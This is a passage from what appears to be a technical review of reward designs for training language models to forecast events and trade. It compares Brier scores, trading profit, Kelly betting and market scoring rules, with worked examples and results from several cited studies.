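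On 404 later deals, the model had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.181 for a version trained without the market's probabilities. Training on the market's probabilities more than halved the calibration error, from 0.081 to 0.039, but made discrimination slightly worse. The probabilities apparently helped the model avoid extreme forecasts but did not help it identify the deals that would fail.

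The model did not simply copy the market either. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with the market's probabilities, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost, a conventional statistical model that received those probabilities as an input. This version of the Brier score gives failed and successful deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals close. It therefore favors forecasters who overstate the risk of failure, so the gain might be smaller on the ordinary score.

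### Selecting examples that beat the crowd

An older method uses both the outcome and the crowd to choose training examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning, and kept only those with a better Brier score than the crowd's.

The researchers recognized that this filter encourages overconfidence. Suppose the crowd's probability is 0.50 and a model always forecasts 0.90. The model's forecast beats the crowd's, and stays in the training set, only when the event occurs. Every remaining forecast is 0.90, even if the event happens only half the time.

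As safeguards, Halawi and colleagues discarded forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to make the training target. A forecast of 0.60 that beat a crowd at 0.50 became a target of 0.55. These steps limit the overconfidence but don't remove its cause. The forecast of 0.60 is still kept only when the event occurs, so the target is 0.55 whether the true probability is 0.40 or 0.70.

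This selection left 13,253 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. Their full system, which averaged forecasts from the tuned and untuned models, had a Brier score of 0.179 on the test questions. The crowd scored 0.149, and combining the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave a score of 0.146. That was a strong result for early 2024, although much of it may have been due to the news search and the averaging.

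### Why developers hide the price

If the prompt contains the market price, a model trained to match that price can earn the full reward by copying it. Once every sampled answer copies the price, all the rewards in the group are equal, and GRPO has no differences to reinforce. The model then gets no practice in weighing evidence, which it would need for questions that have no market price to copy.

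Outcome rewards reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60, copying the price worsens the model's expected Brier score by only 0.01, which is hard to detect when outcomes are noisy. Afifi and colleagues, who trained on outcomes, hid the price for this reason.

The evidence given to a model can also reveal the price. Levy checked 1,024 summaries and found that eight contained the current Polymarket price or a figure close to it. Jajal and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's documents mentioned share prices, from which it could have inferred market expectations.

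Models with no forecasting training can make a forecast worse by departing from the market price they are given. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 markets about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. With news and the previous call's transcript, the model had a Brier score of 0.199. Adding the price to the prompt improved this to 0.167, but the price alone scored 0.140. When the researchers told the model to start from the price and revise it using the evidence, it scored 0.147.

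Kim and colleagues then averaged that revised forecast with the price, giving the price a weight of 0.7, and the score improved to 0.139. The lead over the market is only 0.001 and could easily be chance. Developers can do this averaging after the model has answered, so they can hide the price during training and still use it in the final forecast.

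## The case for trading profit

Profit rewards a model only for information that the market price leaves out. Suppose an event's price and true probability are both 0.95. A model that improves its forecast from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts its expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.05, although it has only caught up with the crowd. Its expected profit is zero both times, because at 0.50 it sells a share for what the share is worth, and at 0.95 it doesn't trade. It can expect a profit only when the price is wrong. The developer needs the price to calculate the profit but can still hide it from the model.

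The crowd's largest mistakes are the most profitable to trade against. A trader who knows the true probability gains 0.03 per share on average when the price is wrong by 0.03, and 0.30 when it is wrong by 0.30. If the trader also buys ten times as many shares in the second case, the average profit is a hundred times as large.

Profit can also account for trading costs. If the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.505 and each trade costs 0.01, buying a share loses 0.005 on average, so the model does best by not trading. Under a scoring rule, it would still score slightly better on average by moving its forecast from 0.50 to 0.505.

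Some people want forecasts for trading, and accuracy doesn't guarantee them a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades. Every AI on it lost money, although several had better scores than the market. Those losses could be a reason to train on profit, but the betting rule may have caused them instead. Gu and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently liquid market, a forecaster who outscores the price can expect a profit by sizing bets with a formula matched to the scoring rule. A developer could therefore train on outcomes and add the formula afterwards.

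The strongest support for profit rewards comes from stock-trading researchers. In *FinRL Contests*, Wang, Holzer and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on internet text cannot capture how financial markets behave, and should learn from the market's response to their signals. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to recommend trades, using rewards based on share prices. In *Towards Smarter Trading*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Li (2026) tries to train such a model without any analyses written by experts. Event-forecasting researchers have tended to use profit as a test. For example, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calculates the average return on a $1 bet in each market to measure the economic value of a model's forecasts.

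### Holding to the outcome or selling early

The simplest profit reward is the gain or loss on one share held to resolution. Take the four forecasts from the GRPO example, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, with a price of 0.50 and a true probability of 0.60. The model sells a share if it forecasts 0.40, makes no trade if it forecasts 0.50, and buys a share if it forecasts 0.70 or 0.80. If the event occurs, the profits are −0.50, 0, 0.50 and 0.50, and if it doesn't, the signs reverse. After GRPO subtracts the group average, the rewards average −0.125, −0.025, +0.075 and +0.075 over many such questions. The model correctly learns to buy, but it earns as much for a forecast of 0.80 as for 0.70.

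Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets by their two fine-tuned models. One model made $52 on bets costing $433 and the other made $54 on bets costing $428, a return of about 12% each. Almost all of one model's profit came from questions priced between 0.40 and 0.60, where prices implied the most uncertainty.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* fixes the amount of money bet instead of the number of shares, which changes which of the crowd's mistakes are most profitable. At a price of 0.50, $1 buys two shares, and if the true probability is 0.60 they pay out $1.20 on average. At a price of 0.05, $1 buys twenty shares, and if the true probability is 0.08 they pay out $1.60 on average. A mistake of 0.03 on an unlikely event is therefore more profitable than a mistake of 0.10 on an event priced at 0.50, so whether the crowd's largest mistakes are the most profitable depends on how the developer sets the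 stakes.

A company's shares have no resolution date, so rewards for stock trading are based on profit from resale. Wang and colleagues define the basic reward as the change in the account's total value. In their example, a model holds 10 shares priced at $200 and buys 5 more, and the price rises to $201. The account gains $15, but $10 comes from shares the model already held. Developers can remove such gains by subtracting a benchmark, such as the result of doing nothing or the return on the whole market.

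A third design adjusts the return for risk. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Two strategies that both average 1% a month above that rate, with standard deviations of 2% and 5%, have monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.2. Developers could adjust resolution profit for risk in the same way.

| Reward | Payout depends on | Kind of profit | Example |
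|---|---|---|---|
| One share held to the outcome | Whether the event occurs | Resolution | Turtel and colleagues (testing only) |
| One dollar held to the outcome | Whether the event occurs | Resolution | *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (testing only) |
| Change in account value | The next price | Resale | Wang and colleagues |
| Return minus a benchmark | A later price, compared with the market or with doing nothing | Resale | Xiao and colleagues (first version), Li |
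| Return adjusted for risk | Price changes relative to their usual size | Usually resale | Xiao and colleagues (final version) |

The same trades can yield very different profits depending on whether they are held to settlement or sold earlier. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, calculated both kinds of profit for trades based on forecasts made without seeing the price. GPT-5.6 Terra's 231 trades lost 13.8 cents per dollar when sold at the benchmark's next time point and 5.7 cents when held to settlement. Three other models also lost money both ways, and lost more by selling early.

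Resale profit was much less noisy than profit from holding to settlement. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra ran from −23.4 to −2.5 cents when it sold early, and from −28.7 to +19.1 cents when it held to settlement. Lower noise and faster feedback are practical reasons to train on resale profit. However, a model trained this way learns to predict what traders will think next, which may differ from what will happen.

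### Trading-R1

Trading-R1 is a 4-billion-parameter model that reads prices, company accounts, news and economic data about one stock. It writes an investment thesis and ends with one of five recommendations: strong sell, sell, hold, buy or strong buy. Trading-R0, an abandoned first version, had the reward closest to actual profit.

That reward is based on the stock's excess return, which is its return over a fixed period minus the market's. A recommendation in the right direction earns more for a larger excess return, up to a cap, but less if its strength doesn't suit the size of the move. The reward also subtracts a trading cost for every buy or sell. Xiao and colleagues multiply the penalty for the wrong direction by an extra factor.

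For illustration, set the maximum reward at 1, the cap at an excess return of 5%, the trading cost at 0.05 and the penalty factor at 1.5. Suppose that excess returns above 3% call for a strong recommendation, and those within 1% of zero call for a hold. If the stock rises 6% and the market 2%, the excess return is 4%, or 0.8 of the cap. The rewards are then:

- **Strong buy:** 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75
- **Buy:** half of 0.8, minus 0.05 = 0.35
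- **Hold:** −1.5 × (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = −1.125
- **Sell or strong sell:** −1.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = −1.25

In a real account, a trader who stays out of the market neither gains nor loses. Xiao and colleagues penalized holding so that the model wouldn't choose it whenever a trade was risky. But if this stock were equally likely to beat or trail the market by 4%, a strong buy would average −0.25 and a hold −1.125. A model that expected a large move but had no idea of its direction would therefore do better by guessing than by holding. This reward loses one of the main attractions of profit, which is that a model without an advantage can stay out of the market without losing anything.

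Trading-R0's training was unstable, and the model often produced short, repetitive analyses. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to mixing the market reward with strict rewards for formatting. For Trading-R1, they trained the model first to structure its analyses, then to use evidence, then to make decisions, with supervised examples before each stage of reinforcement learning.

They also replaced the excess return with a label for each stock and day. They smoothed the share price, took its returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divided each by its recent volatility, and combined them with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top 15% of results for each stock were labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell". The model gets a reward of 1 for matching the label, 0.75 for the right direction but the wrong strength, and a penalty of up to 2.25 for choosing the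 opposite extreme. This reward doesn't subtract the market's return or trading costs, so it is further from profit than the first version.

The paper also defines its labels inconsistently. The text describes returns over the days after the decision, but the printed algorithm subtracts an earlier price from the current one, which gives returns over the days before the decision. If the training code follows the algorithm, training rewarded the model for recognizing a trend already visible in its input rather than for making a profit.

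Xiao and colleagues tested Trading-R1 in simulated trading of five large technology stocks and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 from June to August 2024. Its returns averaged 5.0%, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1 and −1.1% for an untrained Qwen model of the same size. It had the highest return on three of the six assets and the second highest on the other three. A version with only supervised training averaged 1.8% and one with only reinforcement learning averaged 1.5%, so the gain seems to depend on both.

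This is weak evidence of trading skill. The test lasted three months and compared the model with other language models, not with holding the shares. The researchers excluded the test months from training, but their data ran to May 2025, so the model could have learned about the summer of 2024 from later documents. They recommend the model for research support and warn against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

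Weak testing is common in this field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems based on language models and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs and only 50 reported splitting their data in time order.

### Reinforcement learning from market feedback

Wang and colleagues present reinforcement learning from market feedback as a counterpart to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful by rewarding answers people prefer. With market feedback, the reward comes from the market's behavior instead of human ratings. The 2024 FinRL contest, part of a series on reinforcement learning in finance, included a task on this method.

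In FinRL Contest's *Task 2*, contestants trained a model to turn news about a company into a signal, such as a sentiment score between −1 and 1, and could design their own rewards. The test strategy buys the three stocks with the highest signals on the day of the news, bets against the three with the lowest, and closes every position three days later. A model can therefore do well by predicting how traders will react to a story, even if they overreact.

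The winning entry, *FinRLlama* (Grover, 2025), fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on headlines and prices from 2020 to 2022. The model scored each headline and was rewarded when the share price then moved in the direction of its score. In 2023, its results varied less from stock to stock than the original model's. It lost less on ExxonMobil but gained less on Nvidia, and the average return was around zero for both models. Training apparently made the model more cautious without making it clearly more profitable.

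### GRPO applied directly to trading

Li points out that Trading-R1's supervised examples make it hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. The thesis therefore applies GRPO directly to two small general-purpose models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, how many shares to trade, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

The profit reward compares two simulations of the next five trading days, one with the trade and one without it. Li divides the difference by the value of the account and then by 0.02, and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1 and −1. Li then multiplies the result by a factor that favors trades of a meaningful size. If a model with $10,000 buys $1,000 of a stock that rises 5%, it gains $50, or 0.5% of the account. The base reward is tanh(0.005/0.02) = 0.24, and the size factor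 of 1.2 raises it to 0.29.

If the stock rose 40% instead, the profit would be eight times as large, but the reward would be only about 3.4 times as large, at its limit of 1. Li capped the reward so that one lucky week couldn't dominate a training update, and the cap in Trading-R0 has a similar effect. One of the main arguments for profit is that it gives more weight to large gains, but both designs reduce that weight because a large gain in a single trade may be mostly luck.

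Training began with 500 steps on formatting, answer length, factual accuracy and trading rules. For the next 1,000 steps, profit made up 60% of the reward. Li then tested the models on five stocks from November 2025 to March 2026.

| Strategy | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 1.22% | −0.28 | 10.22% |
| Llama, trained | 1.96% | −0.31 | 9.23% |
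| Qwen, untrained | 0.52% | −0.69 | 5.66% |
| Qwen, trained | 0.90% | −0.70 | 2.59% |
| Buying and holding all five stocks | 3.14% | 0.28 | 13.09% |

Both models' returns improved, but their Sharpe ratios hardly changed and neither matched buying and holding. Training Llama for twice as long reduced its return to 1.31%, a drop that Li considers similar to the variation between runs. The original gain of 0.74 points is only slightly larger, so it may also be noise. Even if the gain is real, it could have come from the rewards for following trading rules.

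Only 31% of the trained Llama model's proposals were valid, and many of the others would have spent more cash than it had. When Li retrained it to invest everything or nothing, 73% were valid and the return rose to 3.17%, level with buying and holding. The largest fall in value also grew, to 12.19%, so holding more stock, rather than choosing it better, may explain much of the extra return.

### Profits claimed by forecasting start-ups

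The largest reported profits are founders' own claims. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting founders at a prediction market conference. One said that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another said that their company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Alexander believes them but notes that the stock market result could be luck. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about their results.

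Even if both claims are accurate, they don't show that training on profit works. According to Alexander, such systems are usually general models like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides their research. A company can make money by trading on such a system's forecasts without using profit as a training reward.

Gu and colleagues also separated forecasting from betting when they traded on Kalshi with real money for a month. They applied their betting formula to an AI's forecasts and reported encouraging returns after fees and other trading costs. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) recommends this separation for safety as well. Its trading agent sets stakes and loss limits with fixed rules outside the language model, so the limits still apply when the model is confidently wrong. The separation also lets developers test whether a change improved the forecasts or only the trading.

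## Does profit reward accurate probabilities?

Whether profit rewards accurate probabilities depends on how the developer sets the stake. The table shows the average reward for several forecasts under four betting rules, using the usual example of a price of 0.50 and a true probability of 0.60. It assumes that the model holds every position until the event resolves and bets against the event when its forecast is below 0.50.

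| Forecast | Profit on one share | Profit on 2(p − q) shares, all at 0.50 | Profit on 2(p − q) shares, when buying moves the price to p | Growth in log wealth with Kelly betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.061 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.020 |
| 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.085 |
| 1.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.15 | minus infinity |

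The true probability is the single best forecast only when buying moves the price or when the reward is log wealth. Suppose the true probability is above the price. If the forecaster can buy only one share, every forecast above the price earns the same expected profit. If it can stake more at a constant price, the best forecast is 1.

### One share on every question

As in the earlier GRPO example, a one-share bet earns the same for every forecast on the same side of the price. An honest forecast therefore earns the best possible reward, but so does any exaggerated forecast on the same side.

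Suppose the price is 0.50 and GRPO samples forecasts of 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. All four lead the model to buy, so all four gain 0.50 if the event occurs and lose 0.50 if it doesn't. After GRPO subtracts the group average, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It learns only when its forecasts fall on both sides of the price, and even then it learns only which side to choose.

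Hiding the price from the model can make exaggerated forecasts less profitable. Suppose the market prices half of all questions like this one at 0.50 and half at 0.70, and the true probability is always 0.60. A model that forecasts 0.60 buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.70, gaining an average of 0.10 per share. A model that forecasts 0.80 buys at both prices, so it gains an average of 0.10 per share on half the questions and loses the same amount on the rest. The more prices vary, the closer the model's forecast has to be to the true probability to maximize profit. If prices were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average profit per share would equal ½ minus the Brier score.

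Real prices don't vary at random like this. If one question trades at 0.70 and a similar one at 0.50, traders usually have a reason to think the first event is more likely. If both prices were right, every forecast would earn zero profit on average, so exaggerating a forecast wouldn't lower the average profit.

### Larger stakes for larger disagreements

Traders usually bet more when they disagree more with the market. Suppose the model buys 2(p − q) shares, which is 0.2 shares for a forecast of 0.60 and one share for a forecast of 1, and pays 0.50 for each. Its profit is:

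2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the market's Brier score minus the model's, which measures the model's advantage over the market. The last term is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, so it is never negative.

At a forecast of 0.60, the average advantage is 0.01 and the extra term is 0.01, for a profit of 0.02. At a forecast of 1, the model's Brier score is 0.15 worse than the market's on average, but the extra term is 0.25, so the profit is 0.10. Hiding the price doesn't help here, because a model whose evidence suggests that the price is too low on average still earns the most by answering 1.

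With respect to the forecast p, expected profit has a slope of 2(p* − q) and the expected Brier reward has a slope of 2(p* − p), where p* is the true probability and q is the market price. The profit slope therefore depends on the market's error, not the model's. It doesn't shrink as the forecast approaches the true probability, and it is zero when the market price is correct, however bad the forecast is.

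For the earlier GRPO group of 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, the average pushes are −0.04, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.04 under this profit reward, compared with −0.015, +0.015, +0.015 and −0.015 under the Brier reward. The profit reward pushes the model most strongly toward 0.80, while the Brier reward pushes the model away from it.

### When buying moves the price

The incentive to exaggerate comes from buying any number of shares at the same price. In a real market, a buyer takes the cheapest offers first and pays more for later shares. Suppose that the price rises in a straight line from 0.50 to the forecast while the model buys its 2(p − q) shares. It then pays the average of the two prices, and its profit is:

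2(p − q) × (y − (p + q)/2) = (q − y)² − (p − y)²

The extra term is gone, leaving only the Brier advantage. With a forecast of 0.60, the model buys 0.2 shares at an average price of 0.55, so its expected profit is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.01. With a forecast of 1, it buys one share worth 0.60 at an average price of 0.75, so the model's expected loss is 0.15. A forecast of 0.60 is best because the model then stops buying when the next share costs what it is worth.

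If the price moves halfway to the forecast, the best forecast is 0.70, and if it moves a quarter of the way, the best forecast is 0.90. Exaggeration is therefore most profitable in markets so large that the model's trades barely move the price. It is also profitable in simulations based on past prices, because the model's trades can't change those prices. A developer who trains on simulated profit has to add a charge for price movement, or the model will learn as if it could buy unlimited shares at one price.

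### Kelly betting

The Kelly criterion sets the fraction of wealth to bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a forecast p and a price q, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the fraction as (p − q)/(1 − q) when p is above q, and (q − p)/q when p is below q.

If the forecast p is 0.60 and the price q is 0.50, a bettor with $100 stakes $20 and gets 40 shares. The bettor ends up with $120 if the event occurs and $80 if it doesn't. In general, wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Log wealth grows by log p − log q in the first case and by log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) in the second. This growth equals the forecast's log score minus the price's, so the best forecast is the true probability.

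*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes an example in which a bet multiplies wealth by 1.6 after a win and 0.4 after a loss. These are the multipliers for a forecast of 0.80 at a price of 0.50. If the true probability is 0.60 and the bettor wins 60 of 100 bets, $1,000 shrinks to about 21 cents. With an accurate forecast of 0.60, the same results turn $1,000 into about $7,490.

If stakes are set by the Kelly criterion, the reward must be the logarithm of wealth. Rewarding the dollars gained would again encourage exaggeration, because a bettor who forecasts a probability of 1 stakes everything and after one bet has, on average, 1.20 times the original wealth, compared with 1.04 times for an honest bettor.

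*KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents in betting markets, explains that wealth grows when the agent's model is closer to the truth than the market is. The log score measures this closeness. If the true probability is 0.60, forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 are both off by 0.10, but someone who bets on a forecast of 0.70 against a market price of 0.50 slowly loses money.

Researchers also use the log-score advantage to evaluate forecasters. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the environment in which Ye and colleagues trained their model, calls it Information-α and treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so that one confident mistake can't produce an infinite loss. The trained model was still 0.40 behind the crowd on this measure, so it would lose about a third of its wealth on a typical forecast if it made Kelly bets at the crowd's prices.

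Bettors often stake less than the full Kelly amount because their forecasts may be wrong. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting*, for example, stakes a quarter of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is the same as taking a weighted average of the forecast and the price, then staking the full amount for that average. At a price of 0.50, a quarter of the stake for a forecast of 0.60 equals the full stake for a forecast of 0.525.

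This caution is sensible in trading but harmful in a training reward. If a developer rewards growth in log wealth with quarter stakes, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.90, because 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60. The model would learn to overstate its probabilities to cancel out the caution, so the developer should reduce the stakes only after training.

When Kelly bettors trade with one another, money moves to those with the best log scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs between 0 and 1. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the traders with beliefs near two-thirds were the richest. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so it also moved toward two-thirds. The researchers prove that, when 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's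 total log loss over any number of questions exceeds the best trader's by at most log 100, or about 4.6.

### Market scoring rules

The bet in which buying moves the price to the forecast is an example of a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market that always has a current report, such as 0.50, which anyone can replace with their own. Whoever replaces it receives the score of their report minus the score of the one they replaced.

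With the Brier score, a forecaster who raises the report from 0.50 to 0.60 gains 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 if the event occurs and loses 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.60, the average gain is 0.01. Forecasters can't change the previous report, so the new report with the best expected score also has the best expected payment. This holds for every proper scoring rule.

With a scoring rule, several forecasters may give conflicting answers, and in a market, traders need somebody to trade with. Hanson's market scoring rule was meant to avoid both problems by producing a single forecast however many people take part. If one person raises the report from 0.50 to 0.60 and another raises it to 0.75, the sponsor pays the first person the score for 0.60 and charges the second person the same amount. In total, the sponsor therefore pays only the score of the last report minus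 the score of the starting report.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that this arrangement is equivalent to an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price after each trade. The scoring rule determines how the price changes. With the Brier score, each share bought raises the price by the same amount, as in the example above. With the log score, each share moves the price less near 0 and 1, so moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 takes many more shares than from 0.50 to 0.51.

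A profit reward is equivalent to a proper scoring rule if the price rises in the right way as the model buys. Kalshi and Polymarket don't guarantee this because they match buyers with sellers, so the cost of a large trade depends on which offers are available.

### Why the market's score cancels in GRPO

A developer could skip the simulated market and reward the model's score minus the price's score. In GRPO, this would train the model exactly as the plain score would.

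If the event occurs, the same group of four forecasts, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, earns Brier rewards of −0.36, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.04, and the market earns −0.25. Subtracting the market's reward from each forecast's gives −0.11, 0, +0.16 and +0.21, which average 0.065. Subtracting this average gives −0.175, −0.065, +0.095 and +0.145, the same values as with the plain Brier reward. The market's reward cancels because it is the same for every answer in the group. It doesn't change the standard deviation either, so the values still match if GRPO divides by it.

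Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average doesn't change the expected direction of the plain score's update. It shrinks the update by a fraction 1/N, where N is the number of sampled answers. The reduction is a quarter with 4 answers and about 3% with 32.

This weakens the argument that profit rewards a model only for information the price leaves out. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 0.95. Rewarding the score advantage gives a model that forecasts 0.50 the same push toward 0.95 as rewarding the plain score. Rewarding profit at a constant price gives the model no push on average, but it teaches the model to exaggerate on questions where the price is wrong.

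Developers can still concentrate training on questions where the crowd is likely to be wrong, such as those with little trading, by giving them more weight. This is safe if they set the weights without using the outcomes. It isn't safe to weight each question by how wrong the price turned out to be. Suppose the price is 0.30 and the true probability is 0.40, and the developer multiplies the Brier reward by the market's own Brier score. That score is 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the model earns the most by reporting:

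(0.4 × 0.49) / (0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09) = 0.78

### Accuracy leads to profit, but profit does not prove accuracy

The bet that Gu and colleagues match to the Brier score is the 2(p − q) shares used above. For any proper scoring rule and any prediction market, they prove that the expected profit from the matching bet has three parts:

expected profit = score advantage + divergence − liquidity loss

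Divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is (p − q)². Liquidity loss is the extra cost of buying when the price moves. With a market scoring rule, these two terms cancel. In other markets, a forecaster who outscores the price can expect a profit if the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss.

Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other betting rule offers this guarantee. The result is less restrictive than it sounds on a single yes/no question. There, a forecast can outscore the price only if the true probability is on the forecast's side of the price, so any bet on that side has a positive expected profit before trading costs.

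With three or more outcomes, an accurate forecaster can lose money by using the wrong stakes. In one example, the market gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the forecaster gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market but would lose 28% of their wealth on average with Kelly betting. This is consistent with the earlier Kelly result, because Kelly stakes match the log score, and the forecaster's expected log score is worse than the market's (−2.73 compared with −2.09).

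The theorem shows that accuracy leads to profit. Using profit as a training reward requires the converse, that profit leads to accuracy, but Gu and colleagues have a counterexample with the same price and true probability as in the table above. A forecast of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.33, worse than the price's 0.25, but still earns 0.10 on average from one share. With the matching bet of 0.8 shares, it earns 0.08 on average, which is the sum of the score advantage of −0.08 and the divergence of 0.16.

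### Tests on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested their betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. They simulated bets on Kalshi and Polymarket questions at the prices available when the models made their forecasts, held the bets to resolution, and assumed that buying didn't move the price. The table shows six forecasters' returns from the bet that matches the Brier score, as a percentage of the money staked.

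| Forecaster | Return | Part from score advantage | Part from divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +38.9 | +11.7 | +27.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0 | +12.3 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7 | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | +16.8 | −15.4 | +32.2 |
| Qwen 3.5+, prompt B | +5.6 | −58.4 | +64.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | −5.5 | −37.5 | +32.0 |

Five of the 18 forecasters outscored the market, and all five made a statistically significant profit, with returns between 26% and 39%. Five of the other 13 also made money, but of these, only GPT-5.5 with prompt B had a return clearly above zero. Profit therefore identified the most accurate forecasters in this test but was a poor guide to the others. Even for Claude Fable 5, more than half of the return came from divergence.

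The researchers also created four synthetic forecasters that disagreed with the market in different ways but had the same average Brier score. When all four were less accurate than the market, their losses with the Brier bet ranged from 30% to 77%. A developer who ranked them by profit would see large differences between forecasters with the same average Brier score.

A few large disagreements with the market price can greatly affect profit. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a probability of 0.22 that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month, when a yes share cost $0.98 and a no share cost $0.05. The rainfall was below two inches, and the bet on no returned 1,900%. Gemini 3 had good evidence from weather reports, but most bets made on disagreements this large lose, so a training reward based on such returns would be very noisy.

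Kelly betting did badly in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 lost their entire simulated accounts with it, although both were more accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues explain that Kelly bettors treat their forecasts as true and so bet too much when they are wrong. The formula they print may also contribute. It divides the gap between forecast and price by 1 − q for every bet, where q is the price, but a bet against the event should be divided by q. At a price of 0.90 and a forecast of 0.70, the correct stake is 22% of the account. The printed formula gives 200%, and the simulation lets the bettor borrow to stake that much.

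In the live trial on Kalshi, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 over 26 days in April and May 2026, after paying $26.31 in fees. The return was 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The agent adjusted its positions every two hours, so its gains include profit from selling shares before questions resolved. For example, it bet that the US president would sign no executive orders in a particular week. It sold some of its shares as their price rose and held 23 until the question resolved, for a total profit of $19.23.

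Gu and colleagues present the trial as a check that their bets can stay profitable after real trading costs, and say it was too limited to establish a reliable advantage. One of them, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi Research, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that accurate forecasters can make money on its exchange. The trial also used an existing model, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if profit were its training reward.

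### Profitable models that are less accurate than the market

In another example, Turtel and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket. Their two fine-tuned models made $52 and $54, a return of about 12%, although the market was more accurate than they were. OpenAI's o1 made $39, and the untrained model also made a smaller profit than the fine-tuned ones.

Because the models traded one share per question, they only had to judge correctly whether the probability was above or below the market price. When the price was between 0.40 and 0.60, one model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (95% interval 8.0 to 15.7). When the price was closer to 0 or 1, the same model did no better than chance.

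Poor forecasts on those confident questions worsen a model's Brier score but may cost it little money. If the price and the true probability are both 0.05, a forecast of 0.20 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225. A model that buys one share based on that forecast loses only the one-cent trading cost on average. A model can therefore have useful information about some questions, make a profit, and still give worse probabilities than the market overall. The simulated profits may be too high because the researchers used the last quoted price, and a real trader might not have been able to trade at that price.

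Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, argue that traders should deliberately train for this kind of profit by making a model's mistakes differ from the market's, even if its predictions become less accurate. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60. A forecast of 0.45 is much more accurate than a forecast of 0.90, but it is too low by even more than the price is, so the trader sells and loses 0.10 per share on average. With the forecast of 0.90, the trader buys and gains 0.10 per share on average. Training this way is reasonable for someone who only wants to trade, but a user who asked the model for a probability would be better off with 0.45.

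A model can also learn to predict outcomes correctly more often and yet make less money. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict whether Bitcoin's price would rise, fall or stay about the same the next day. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model classified more days correctly than the original model but had a lower return in simulated trading.

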